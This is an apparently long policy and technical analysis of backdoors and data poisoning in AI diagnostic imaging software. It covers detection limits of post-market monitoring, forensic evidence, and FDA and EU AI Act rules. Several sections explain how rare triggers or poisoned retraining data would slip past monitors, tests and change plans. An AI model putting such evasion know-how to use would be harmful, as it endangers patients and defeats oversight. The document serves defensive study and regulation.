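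Babic and colleagues describe a patient whose HeartFlow heart analysis was negative in January 2019. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the earlier result had been wrong. The incident report classified the event as an injury, and HeartFlow investigated and blamed an analyst's mistake, not the software. Detecting the false negative depended on the patient becoming ill, and finding its cause depended on the company that made the product. If an insider had planted a backdoor, the insider's own employer would have been responsible for the investigation.

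Some errors may not count as malfunctions. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, it may be working correctly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. Only results from many patients can show whether its probabilities are accurate. Babic and colleagues suggest that makers report every three months on significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use. These reports could help an investigator connect new errors to retraining, although they would not reveal poisoned data by themselves.

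### When monitoring would notice

Monitoring can detect patterns that are invisible in individual reports. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance encourages manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring performance after sale, according to *From Bench to Bedside*, an article on governing health care AI.

Suppose a hospital confirms 500 cases of pneumonia a month, and its software normally flags 90% of them. This monthly sensitivity varies by chance, with a standard error, or typical variation, of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), about 1.3 percentage points. To avoid too many false alarms, the hospital investigates only when sensitivity drops by at least three standard errors, or about 4 points.

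Let *r* be the share of pneumonia films that carry a trigger, and suppose the software flags only 5% of those films. Overall sensitivity then drops by 0.85*r*. If the hospital pools its results over time, the expected drop reaches three standard errors after *n* cases, where

*n* = 9 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.85*r*)² ≈ 1.12 / *r*²

| Share of pneumonia films with the trigger | Drop in sensitivity | Cases needed | Time at 500 cases a month |
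|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17 points | 28 | 2 days |
| 5% | 4.25 points | 450 | 4 weeks |
| 1% | 0.85 points | 11,200 | Nearly 2 years |
| 0.1% | 0.085 points | 1.1 million | Nearly 190 years |

The hospital would quickly notice a common trigger, but if the trigger appeared on only 1% of pneumonia films, about 112 patients would have had a triggered film before the drop in performance reached the alarm level. Monitoring would not detect an attack on a single patient.

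Even these times are optimistic, because they assume that the hospital soon learns the right diagnosis for every patient. The hospital may not find out about a missed cancer for years. If the radiologist agrees with the software's mistake, a check that compares the two readings will record the mistake as a correct result.

A hospital could instead monitor the share of films the software flags, which requires no confirmed diagnoses. If the software reads 5,000 films a month, 10% of them show pneumonia and specificity is 90%, it should flag about 18% of all films. A backdoor would lower that share by three standard errors, or 1.6 percentage points, only if its trigger were on about 19% of pneumonia films. If the trigger were on 5% of them, this check would usually miss the backdoor in any given month, while confirmed diagnoses would reveal it in about four weeks.

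Neither check will show a drop in performance if triggered films have arrived at a steady rate since installation, so the hospital should also compare its results with the performance the maker reported before sale.

Breaking the results down by scanner, site, patient group and software version makes some triggers much easier to find. If the trigger is a marking from one scanner, sensitivity on that scanner's films will fall from 90% to 5%, and ten confirmed cases may be enough to show it. But the hospital has to choose the right category. Comparing clock-change days with other days could have exposed the PET/CT fault, though few people would think to do that. Comparing rare cases across hospitals would help, but Abtahi and colleagues warn that privacy laws can restrict this.

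### Telling sabotage from drift or bias

A sudden drop in performance can have many innocent causes. Drift means conditions have changed since training, for example because the hospital bought a new scanner or began treating different patients. Bias may have been in the model from the start if the training data represented some groups poorly.

To investigate a suspicious error, the examiner needs to repeat the reading exactly. This requires the original image from the scanner, the copy that reached the model, the model file then in use and its settings, along with records of the model's raw score and what the radiologist saw. CISA complained that the Contec function overwrote files without recording which ones, so a hospital could not know what software a monitor was running. A diagnostic system can avoid this by logging a cryptographic hash of the model file with each result. The hash is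 a short code calculated from the file's contents, and almost any change to the file changes it. The examiner can compare the logged hash with that of the version the maker released.

| Possible cause | What the examiner would expect to see | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Errors begin or increase as patients, scanners or working practices change | Dates, scanner details and patient mix |
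| Bias from training | Errors concentrate in certain groups from the start | Results by group, and the original training data |
| Replaced model file | Answers change suddenly without an official update | File hashes and server access logs |
| Film altered on its way to the model | The scanner's original gets the right answer and the altered copy does not | Both copies, and the archive's access logs |
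| Backdoor planted in training | The genuine model file repeats the error until the examiner removes a particular feature from the film | Training data, label changes, code and records of who handled them |

An incident may have more than one cause, since a trigger added to an archived film works only if the model has a backdoor. To check for a backdoor, the examiner can add the same feature to other films. If the answer changes on nearly all of them, the training records could help show whether the cause is an accidental shortcut or sabotage. A scanner marking that happened to be common on healthy films suggests a shortcut, whereas a batch of diseased films that one user marked and relabelled as healthy suggests sabotage.

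The hospital should keep these logs on a separate system that its imaging administrators cannot edit. Otherwise, an intruder using an administrator's session could alter an image and then erase the evidence. The hospital also has to keep the logs for years, since a missed cancer may take that long to appear.

Even good technical records may not identify the attacker or the motive. Amazon reconstructed the MONAI Label intrusion because the attackers had left their control panel, which held the agents' instructions and history, online without a password. An examiner investigating a backdoor from a pretrained model would have to rely on whatever records the supplier had kept.

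## How the US regulator treats the risk

In the United States, federal statutes and FDA regulations bind device makers. FDA guidance is advisory, so "should" in a guidance document marks a recommendation, and a maker may use another method that satisfies the law. Industry standards are also voluntary, even those the FDA has recognised. Data poisoning and backdoored models are mentioned only in the guidance, not in the binding rules on device security, so the legal question is whether broader duties to keep a device secure cover them.

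### What section 524B requires

In December 2022, Congress added section 524B, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, effective March 29, 2023. The section applies to anyone who asks the FDA to authorise a "cyber device". A device meets this definition if it can connect to the internet, has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats, and includes software that its maker has validated, installed or authorised.

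The FDA interprets "can connect to the internet" broadly. Its main guidance on the subject, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), includes devices that could connect by any means, even if the maker never intended them to. A USB or serial port is enough. Diagnostic software that runs in a cloud or receives images over a hospital network therefore qualifies, and a scanner with built-in AI probably does too.

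The maker of a cyber device has three main duties. It must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including coordinated vulnerability disclosure (an arrangement for receiving reports of flaws and telling users about them). It must maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure", and release patches. The maker can fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular update cycle, but it must address critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. It must also provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the product's software components. The FDA may add further requirements by regulation, according to its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

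A submission that leaves out the required information may not get a full review. Won and Shapiro (2023) reported in *It's the Law Now* that on October 1, 2023, the section would join the FDA's "refuse to accept" checklist, which reviewers use to turn away incomplete submissions.

A maker that fails to maintain secure processes or release the required patches also commits a "prohibited act". The U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings* allows a court to order the maker to stop, and the section after it sets the penalties. The maker can face a civil penalty of up to $15,000 for each violation and $1 million in a single proceeding, before adjustment for inflation. A criminal conviction can bring up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, rising to three years and $10,000 for repeat offences or an intent to defraud or mislead.

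This duty concerns the maker's processes, so a maker that let anyone edit its training data might have broken it even if nobody planted a backdoor. Shipping a backdoored model does not obviously break the duty if the maker took reasonable precautions.

The three duties apply when a maker files a submission, so they do not cover many older products. Most of the 691 AI-enabled devices that Lin and colleagues studied, all cleared by July 2023, must have been submitted to the FDA before the section took effect. Their makers have to meet the duties only when they file again, for example for a major change. Congress did preserve the FDA's general authority over the safety of older devices, which may include their cybersecurity.

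### Do weights and training data belong in an SBOM?

The statute requires a software bill of materials (SBOM) to include "commercial, open-source, and off-the-shelf software components" but does not define a component. FDA guidance describes an inventory that also covers the maker's own software and everything that software depends on. The FDA recommends listing whether each component is still supported, when that support will end, and any known vulnerabilities. The programming libraries that run a model plainly belong in this inventory.

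A model's weights arguably belong in the software bill of materials (SBOM). In a footnote on programmable hardware, the FDA uses a definition of software from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that includes "computer programs and data stored in hardware". Weights are stored data, and they determine a diagnosis more directly than most of the program code. A pretrained model from another company is also the kind of outside component an SBOM is supposed to list.

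However, the FDA uses that definition to explain why programmable hardware can count as a cyber device, not to set the contents of an SBOM. Its advice on SBOMs does not mention weights, so a maker could plausibly list its diagnostic program as one component without mentioning the pretrained model inside it. Training data are even harder to include because they normally stay with the maker and are not part of the installed product.

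| Item | Does it belong in the SBOM? | How an entry could help |
|---|---|---|
| Library that runs the model | Yes | Shows which products a known flaw in the library affects |
| Pretrained model from a supplier | Arguable | Shows which products to check if someone finds a backdoor in it |
| The maker's final weights | Arguable | Shows which version a hospital has |
| Training images and labels | Probably not | Could help trace poisoned data to its source |

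Even a complete software bill of materials (SBOM) would not reveal an unknown backdoor, because it only lets people match components against known problems. But if a backdoor were discovered in a pretrained model, an SBOM that listed the model could help people find the affected products, and there may be many. Makers therefore have a reason to list such models whether or not the law requires it. Some researchers and companies want a separate AI bill of materials (AIBOM) to cover models and data.

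### Judging risk without a history of attacks

The FDA issued its current security guidance on February 3, 2026. It replaced a version from June 2025, partly to match a new quality regulation that had taken effect the day before. The regulation legally requires makers to validate software, manage risks and ensure that suppliers meet their requirements. The guidance is not binding. *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), an article by lawyers, points out that it does not mandate specific technical measures.

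The FDA recommends that makers build a threat model, an organised account of how someone might attack the device and what would stop them. It should cover risks from the supply chain, manufacturing, deployment, maintenance and updates. These categories are broad enough to include all five points where an attacker could insert a backdoor. Makers should also assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter data travelling across it. The FDA asks separately for a "multi-patient harm view", a description of how the system would withstand an attack that could harm many patients at once.

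The agency says nobody can use historical data or modelling to quantify how likely security failures are, because they can be deliberate. This matters for backdoors, which are planted on purpose. The agency says makers should instead judge exploitability, meaning how feasible it is for an attacker to use a weakness and by what technical means. Before a device goes on sale, a maker can either assume the worst case and add suitable controls, or justify a milder assessment that holds for the device's whole life. If a hired tester exploits a flaw, the maker should expect attackers to get better at exploiting it over time.

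In performance validation, by contrast, rare errors barely affect the estimates. This is usually reasonable, because rare errors in ordinary use harm few people.

The FDA gives the example of a software fault that seems acceptable because it occurs only sporadically, until an attacker learns to trigger it continuously. A backdoor could pose a similar problem. Suppose its trigger is a mark that appears by accident on one film in 100,000. A hospital that reads 5,000 films a month, a tenth of them showing pneumonia, would expect one accidentally marked pneumonia film about every 17 years. That risk might be acceptable in a safety analysis based on frequency, but a security analysis would have to cover who could add the mark on purpose, and the 17-year figure would be irrelevant if a technician could do it in a minute.

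Under this approach, a maker cannot leave poisoning out of its threat model just because nobody has confirmed a backdoor in an authorised diagnostic device. The maker can still rank threats, for example by how easy they are to carry out. If dozens of people can edit the training labels, poisoning is easier than an attack that requires control of the maker's training computers.

Makers usually assess how easily a known flaw could be exploited, so they cannot score a backdoor they have not found. They can still score the weakness that would let one in, such as an archive where users can change labels without leaving a record. Without probabilities, it is also hard to tell when a maker has done enough. The FDA says security work and documentation should increase with the risk, which leaves a lot to the judgement of makers and reviewers.

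### What the recommended security tests would find

The FDA recommends several kinds of security test. In fuzz testing, testers feed the device malformed or unexpected inputs to see whether it handles them properly. In penetration testing, they try to break in, and the maker reports who they were, how independent they were, how long they worked and what they found. Other tests scan for known vulnerabilities or search the code for weaknesses such as built-in passwords. The FDA suggests repeating security tests after release, perhaps once a year.

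Code analysis is well suited to conventional backdoors like the suspected one in the Contec patient monitor, but it does not show how a model's millions of weights will respond to a marked X-ray. Fuzz testing is also poorly suited to finding a backdoor in the weights, because an X-ray with a small square in the corner is a valid image and "normal" is a valid answer. The program does not crash, and a tester who does not know the right diagnosis would see nothing wrong. Penetration testing is more useful because it could show that an outsider can reach the training archive or replace the model file, although it would not find a backdoor already in the weights.

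The FDA's guidance is strongest against someone replacing the model file. It recommends that devices reject software updates without a valid cryptographic signature, check software again before running it, and store security logs off the device. But the FDA cautions that cryptographic authentication verifies the integrity of data, not their validity. If a manufacturer signs a model that already has a backdoor, every hospital's system will accept it as genuine.

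### The draft guidance on AI

The January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is more specific about attacks on models. It was still a draft in October 2026, so it was not yet even the agency's settled advice.

In its section on cybersecurity, the FDA lists data poisoning, model theft, inputs designed to deceive a model, and leaks of training data. It also lists attacks that cause overfitting, bias or a gradual decline in performance. The FDA classes backdoors under bias, as something an attacker can embed during training "to later trigger biased behaviors". This is an odd category for them, since a backdoor may target a single patient and cause no general bias.

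In its draft, the FDA asks makers for fuzz and penetration testing "at minimum". To defend against poisoning, it suggests they consider authenticating and cleaning data, looking for anomalies, and using cryptographic hashes to detect changes. Anomaly detection could include the methods that Tamang tested, though the FDA does not name them. A hash helps only if the maker calculates it before an attacker changes the data.

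Some of the other suggestions could make backdoors harder to find. Secure multi-party computation lets hospitals train a model together without sharing their data, but it may also prevent anyone from checking the images for poisoned ones. The FDA also suggests hidden watermarks to prove ownership of a model, but these may themselves be backdoors, as the StealthMark watermark is.

The draft's advice on ordinary data management may protect better against poisoning than its list of security techniques. The FDA recommends that annotators assess each case independently and that makers explain how they resolve disagreements. If three people label each film and the majority decides, one dishonest annotator cannot get a pneumonia film labelled "normal". Someone with access to the finished labels could still change one, but hashes calculated straight after labelling would reveal the change.

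Together these measures would push an attacker towards poisoning images that keep their correct labels. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments, such attacks mostly failed against networks trained from scratch. The measures would not help if a pretrained model already contained a backdoor, and labelling a very large dataset three times is expensive.

The FDA also wants test data kept away from the developers and preferably drawn from different hospitals. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. This separation prevents poisoned data from inflating the test results. Suppose a maker pools 10,000 films, 100 of them poisoned, and picks 2,000 at random for testing. About 20 films falsely labelled "normal" will end up in the test set, and the maker will count them as correct answers when the backdoored model calls them "normal".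 Test films from other hospitals would remove that error, but they would not contain the trigger, so the backdoored model would still pass.

For performance validation, the draft recommends setting success criteria in advance, justifying the sample size, reporting confidence intervals and breaking results down by patient group, hospital and equipment. If the software assists a doctor, the maker should normally compare doctors' performance with and without it. The FDA also suggests testing how well the model performs under "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data". A maker could use that test to try marks, borders and textures that an attacker might choose as triggers, but this part of the draft does not specifically recommend this.

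Monitoring after sale is mostly voluntary. The FDA says it generally does not require a performance monitoring plan for a 510(k) device unless the rules for that type of device require one. The 510(k) route accounts for 96% of the authorisations that Alshahrani counted. The agency can more readily make monitoring a condition for De Novo and premarket approval devices.

### CR515 and the questions reviewers ask

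AAMI, a US organisation that develops standards for medical technology, published CR515, a report on security problems specific to machine-learning devices, in 2025. The FDA's recognition of the report took effect on February 19, 2026, according to Arnett in *24×7 Magazine*, a trade publication for hospital equipment managers. Makers can now cite CR515 in FDA submissions to help explain their security work, but recognition does not make it mandatory.

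*FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that CR515 describes 15 types of threat, including poisoning that introduces backdoors, manipulation of a model's predictions while it runs, and compromised machine-learning libraries or other third-party components. CR515 therefore addresses backdoors much more directly than section 524B, and it calls for makers to link each threat to possible patient harm.

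CR515 is a "consensus report", a format that AAMI uses to publish expert advice quickly on new problems. Eric Henry, a quality consultant whom Arnett interviewed, called its list of considerations valuable but criticised the format. A consensus report goes through less demanding review and approval than a full standard, and Henry said this one does not make clear how its advice fits into makers' existing procedures for developing medical software. Two makers could both claim to have considered poisoning and mean very different things. AAMI's Matt Williams said there were no immediate plans to turn CR515 into a full standard.

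Voluntary documents can still affect what the FDA demands. Henry reported seeing the agency cite or copy recognised standards in letters about deficient submissions and in inspection findings. Hogan Lovells describes a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about security in AI devices, including about data poisoning. Some of these questions went to companies whose products had only a USB port, or that had never had to provide security documents before.

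This is useful evidence that reviewers have become more interested in poisoning, but it comes from only one firm. The article does not report how many questions the FDA asked or what answers satisfied it. A reviewer might accept a page on access controls or insist on tests of the trained model, and these would provide very different protection.

### Retraining and planned updates

The same December 2022 law that created section 524B also gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). In its guidance on these plans for AI, the agency recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol should explain how the maker will collect new data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. If the new model fails the agreed tests, the maker should not release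 it under the plan.

A poisoned update could reach hospitals under a PCCP. Suppose a plan allows retraining on new chest X-rays if sensitivity and specificity stay above 88% on a protected test set. An attacker adds poisoned X-rays to the new training data. The test set contains no triggers, so it doesn't reveal the backdoor, and the retrained model scores 90% on both measures. The maker then releases the model without a new submission, as the plan allows.

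Removing the PCCP might not prevent this, because the poisoned model would produce equally good test results for a new submission. The FDA's 2026 guidance may also draw attention away from such changes. It lists "a change to an algorithm without change to architecture/software structure/connectivity" among changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity. Makers can submit less security documentation for these changes, and the agency intends to concentrate on changes that affect security controls.

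Retraining closely fits that description because it can change every weight while leaving the program and its connections untouched. The classification makes sense for conventional software security, where such a change gives attackers no new way into the device, but it is a poor fit for poisoning. The FDA qualifies the classification with "in general" and will consider known security concerns whatever the change, so a reviewer could still ask where the new training data came from.

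A well-written predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could offer better protection than a series of separate submissions, because the FDA can examine the safeguards before any retraining begins. For example, its protocol could limit which hospitals supply data and require the maker to run the existing model on new films before training on them. If that model is clean, its readings should differ from the false labels on most poisoned films.

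In Tamang's experiment, the clean network misclassified about 13% of ordinary films but classified only 2.9% of marked pneumonia films as normal. At those rates, if 250 of 5,000 new films were poisoned, the network's output would differ from the labels on about 640 ordinary films and 243 poisoned ones, so clinicians could find nearly all the poisoned films by checking about 880 films instead of 5,000. This is a rough estimate from a small experiment. The check would not work if the existing model already had the same backdoor or if the poisoned films had correct labels.

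### If someone found a backdoor in a cleared device

If a researcher reported that a small mark causes a cleared pneumonia detector to label diseased films as normal, the maker would first reproduce the error and find out which versions it affects. It would then decide whether the risk is "controlled", meaning the remaining risk of harm to patients is acceptably low, or "uncontrolled". A backdoor that reliably hides pneumonia would be hard to call controlled, particularly in software that reports without a radiologist. Temporary measures might reduce the risk, such as turning off automatic reporting or cropping out the part of the image where the mark appears.

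The maker would need to assess the risk without waiting to find out whether anyone planted the backdoor, because an investigation could take months and patients would be exposed in the meantime.

Section 524B requires the maker to have a plan that includes procedures for disclosing flaws. The FDA says these could cover flaws the maker finds itself as well as those reported by outsiders. Hospitals need to know which versions are affected and what to do until there is a fix, but publishing a backdoor's exact trigger at the same time would show attackers how to use it. The maker could share the trigger privately with the FDA and CISA and publish it after most hospitals have updated.

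Replacing or repairing the software would probably count as a correction, and the FDA could classify it as a recall even if the product stayed in the hospital, as it did with the IntelePACS software. A maker must normally report a correction to the FDA within ten working days of starting it if the correction is meant to reduce a risk to health. It must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days of learning of them. If a maker refused to act and serious harm was reasonably likely, the FDA could order a recall.

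Under its 2016 guidance on security after sale, which still applies, the FDA does not intend to enforce the reporting rule for corrections for an uncontrolled vulnerability if four conditions are met. There must be no known deaths or serious injuries, and the maker must warn customers within 30 days, fix the problem within 60 days and take part in an organisation that shares information about threats. Sixty days may be enough to patch a few lines of code, but it is very little time to find the poisoned data, train a new model and validate it, so a maker might have to withdraw the feature or return to an older version. The FDA generally advises against such downgrades, but allows them when they are absolutely necessary for safety.

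Section 524B requires device makers to patch critical vulnerabilities as soon as possible. A footnote in the FDA's 2026 guidance describes a patch as an action that "modifies device code", but giving a model new weights might leave the code unchanged. The wording shows that the FDA had conventional software in mind. It would still be strange to conclude that a maker had no duty to replace a dangerous model, especially as the statute itself does not limit patches to code.

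The maker must also decide whether the repaired product needs a new submission. A 510(k) device needs one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A change that only strengthens security usually does not, but a retrained model may give different answers for ordinary patients, so retraining is harder to treat as just a security fix. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) might cover the change if it allows this kind of retraining. Section 524B applies to any new submission for a cyber device, even if the original product predates the law.

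None of these steps automatically corrects past diagnoses. If the maker knows the trigger, it can help hospitals search stored films for the trigger and ask radiologists to reread the films that contain it. If the maker has found only suspicious behaviour in the weights, hospitals may not know which patients to call back.

### Do the current rules already cover backdoors?

US rules arguably cover backdoors. Congress required reasonable assurance that a device is secure and did not limit this to particular attacks. The FDA defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a system, procedure, internal control, human behaviour or implementation. A hidden response to a trigger fits this definition, and so does a labelling process that lets one person insert it. The binding quality regulation also requires device makers to control their suppliers, which should include the supplier of a pretrained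 model.

The FDA can also act on this reading before a device reaches patients. In a 510(k) review, it can ask for more evidence about a new security risk and refuse clearance if the answer is inadequate. The agency gives the example of alarm software that lacks the encryption needed to resist a recently identified threat. Both the draft guidance and CR515 now recognise poisoning as a threat, so a maker would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen it.

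One objection is that these rules are designed for vulnerabilities that somebody can identify, list and patch. A manufacturer could submit a complete software bill of materials (SBOM), pass every recommended test, sign its software and still sell a backdoored model. The documents that name backdoors are a draft and a voluntary report. The FDA's definition of cybersecurity focuses on unauthorised access to information in a device, or its modification or misuse, but someone with permission to edit the training data may poison it before the device exists.

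The first reading is more convincing as a matter of legal authority, because the FDA's advice on threat models explicitly includes the supply chain and manufacturing, so it cannot apply only to attacks on finished devices. The FDA could therefore demand evidence about poisoning now and act against a maker that ignored it. But a hospital cannot infer from a clearance that anyone has searched the model for a backdoor. No binding rule specifically requires that search, and the FDA does not routinely ask for the training images it would need to repeat it.

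## Rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and international guidance

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a binding law that names data poisoning. But the relevant part does not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and a pending reform could exempt them. For now, makers of diagnostic software in Europe follow older device law, which covers IT security only in general terms.

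### IT security in EU device law

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021. A separate regulation, the IVDR, sets similar rules for tests on samples from the body and covers most software that analyses tissue slides. Kamenjašević and Biasin (2023) explain in *Transatlantic Perspectives on AI-Based Medical Device Cybersecurity* that the MDR's security provisions are in Annex I, its list of safety requirements. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, with risk management that includes information security, and must verify and validate it. They must protect a device, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop it working as intended. They must also state which network and security measures a hospital needs to run the software.

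Annex I does not mention training data or model weights, but there is a good argument that it covers poisoning. Training is part of developing the software, and a manufacturer that follows the state of the art should know about a threat that researchers have described for years. Kamenjašević and Biasin say that poisoning a device's data could count as a cyberattack on the device, because false data can lead to wrong predictions about a patient's health. The rule on unauthorised access is less helpful, because a technician who poisons an archive may have permission to edit it.

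Such broad wording leaves room for dispute about how much security is enough, or whether a product must demonstrate any. Medtech Insight's *Avoiding MDR Pitfalls On Cybersecurity* discusses an alleged disagreement between a notified body and a manufacturer over which products must meet the security requirements. The directives that the MDR replaced had no such requirements. Some devices certified under those directives can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class.

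The main guidance on these provisions is MDCG 2019-16, from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together national regulators and is chaired by the Commission. It interprets Annex I as calling for security at every stage, from the first list of requirements to updates after sale. It also connects security to safety, so a maker that finds a weakness should work out how it could harm a patient. For example, if one person can change training labels unnoticed, the risk file should explain how this could lead to a missed case of pneumonia.

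The test methods in MDCG 2019-16 are much the same as the FDA's and also miss backdoors in a model's weights. *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices*, a handbook chapter by Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen, points out that the guidance isn't binding. The chapter calls poisoning the most significant vulnerability of machine-learning systems but notes that there are no known examples of a successful attack. It describes a 2015 experiment on healthcare datasets that cut models' accuracy by as much as 24%, a loss large enough for an ordinary test to reveal.

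### What a notified body examines

A notified body works mainly from the maker's documents, including the risk analysis, security test reports and clinical evidence, though it can ask for further tests. It doesn't read the documents for every product before issuing a certificate. It must assess at least one representative device from each generic group in class IIb, which covers medium to high risk, and one from each broader category in class IIa, the next class down. If a company has eight class IIa imaging products in one category, the notified body may have read only one of the eight files by then. That file might show a weakness in how the company controls access to all its training data, but it would not show a doubtful pretrained model used in one of the other seven products.

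The MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025) confirms that these sampling rules will also apply to checks under the AI Act. Software that a hospital builds for its own patients does not need a notified body, and being a medical device does not make it high-risk under the AI Act.

### What Article 15 of the AI Act asks for

The AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body has to assess the device. This covers nearly all AI diagnostic software in class IIa and above. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life.

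Its fifth paragraph lists attacks specific to AI, including data poisoning, model poisoning (defined as tampering with pretrained components used in training), inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. Where appropriate, the maker must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these attacks. The law therefore clearly covers a backdoor that arrives in a supplier's model, whereas in the United States a maker can dispute whether the model belongs in a software bill of materials (SBOM).

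Article 15 of the EU AI Act is harder to apply to insiders, because it requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" and an employee who is allowed to edit labels is not an unauthorised third party. However, the article's sentence on data poisoning has no such limit. Article 10 also requires training data to be as free of errors as possible, which covers a pneumonia film falsely labelled "normal", whoever labelled it.

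The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) recommends that manufacturers secure stored and transmitted data, prevent unauthorised access and poisoning, and detect and respond to incidents. It says these measures also apply during model development, including to the training, validation and test data. Cybersecurity belongs in the risk management and quality systems that device law already requires, and the notified body assesses it as part of those systems. Manufacturers can put everything into a single set of technical documents.

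The AI Act also explicitly gives notified bodies the right to examine the training, validation and test data where relevant to their assessment. If they are not satisfied with the maker's tests, they must carry out their own. They can also get access to the trained model and its weights, but only with a reasoned request and after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. With this access, a notified body could run spectral signatures or trigger reconstruction itself. The law doesn't require this, and few notified bodies are likely to have much experience with these methods.

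### Could a maker comply without testing for backdoors?

A maker could probably comply with Article 15 of the EU AI Act without searching its finished model for a backdoor. The article requires measures against attacks only where they are appropriate. Suppose a company trains a pneumonia detector from scratch on chest X-rays that three people have labelled independently, hashes the data straight after labelling, and logs every later change. The company could reasonably argue that these measures are enough. The law can't sensibly require proof that a model has no backdoor, because no known test can provide it.

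The argument is much weaker for a company that starts with someone else's pretrained model, because its hashes and labelling records cover only its own films, not the supplier's data. If the supplier doesn't provide good records, the main evidence the company can produce itself comes from examining the model. A notified body could then reasonably ask for trigger reconstruction.

Trigger reconstruction has the weaknesses described earlier, and a maker might present a clean result as proof of safety. These are reasons to interpret the results carefully, but not to skip the test when the model's history is unknown.

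The AI Act also requires makers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance. One of these metrics could be resistance to plausible triggers. For example, a maker could add each of 20 marks in turn to 500 pneumonia films and require that no mark lower sensitivity by more than five percentage points. That would take 10,000 readings, which a computer could do easily. The test would expose a crude backdoor if its trigger resembled one of the 20 marks, but would probably miss a faint trigger spread across the whole image.

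Technical standards will partly determine how strict Article 15 is in practice. Once the EU has formally listed a standard under the AI Act, a maker that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. If the cybersecurity standard requires only a documented process, makers will have little legal reason to search their models for backdoors. A maker that fails to meet its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

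### The new start date

The AI Act originally set August 2, 2027 as the start date for its rules on high-risk AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, postponed that date. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) states that the duties for AI covered by sector-specific safety law now start on August 2, 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the new date applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The delay therefore covers Article 15, which is in section 2.

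A product on sale by that date must meet the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Much of the diagnostic software now in hospitals could therefore remain exempt from Article 15 for years.

Device makers had hoped for more than a delay. MedTech Europe, the industry association, reports that the Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into device law, but the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping both sets of rules. The reforms removed only machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that, for other products, the Commission can limit AI Act duties where sector law already has similar ones. The Commission would find it hard to limit the poisoning clause this way today, because the MDR has no equally specific requirement.

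### The proposal to revise device law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published on December 16, 2025, would move the MDR and IVDR from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to products in Section B, but the Commission must take those duties into account when it writes detailed rules under the sector's own law. Article 15 of the AI Act would therefore no longer bind makers of diagnostic software directly, and the EU would need new rules under device law to replace it.

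The proposal would explicitly mention cybersecurity in Annex I of the MDR, which would make it harder to dispute that a product must be secure. But a general reference would not settle whether a maker must check a pretrained model, so the detailed rules would matter more.

Several other changes would affect the chances of finding a backdoor:

- A notified body could assess one representative device for a maker's entire portfolio of class IIa and IIb products. It would no longer have to reassess representative files systematically after certification, and could audit some makers only every two years.
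- Some software would move to a lower risk class. If it no longer needed a notified body, it would also cease to be high-risk under the AI Act's rule for medical devices.
- Hospitals could in some cases pass software they had built themselves to other hospitals, if this served patient safety or public health.
- Makers would have to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents even if they did not qualify as serious incidents under device law. National cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency would receive the reports. A break-in at a training archive might become reportable this way, even if the maker caught it before releasing a poisoned model.
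- Notified bodies and makers could agree on a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), much as in the United States.

The Commission estimates that its simplifications would save more than €3 billion a year. It argues that current procedures are so slow and expensive that some devices disappear from the market, which also harms patients. The proposal would reduce independent checking before sale and improve the reporting of attacks afterwards. This would weaken protection against poisoning attacks that nobody notices, because they cannot be reported.

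National governments have not agreed on every point. In June 2026, the Council of the EU's progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), recorded that several of them supported a single set of rules on AI devices. Some wanted stronger powers to set AI requirements within device law, and governments were still discussing how much cybersecurity law to include. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's health committee has since approved its own amendments, which largely keep the Commission's text. As of June, the full Parliament aimed to vote in early 2027.

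The Council reached political agreement on its position on December 8, 2026, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, the German association of TÜV testing companies, welcomes some of the changes but warns that fewer independent checks and lower requirements for AI could create safety gaps. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable.

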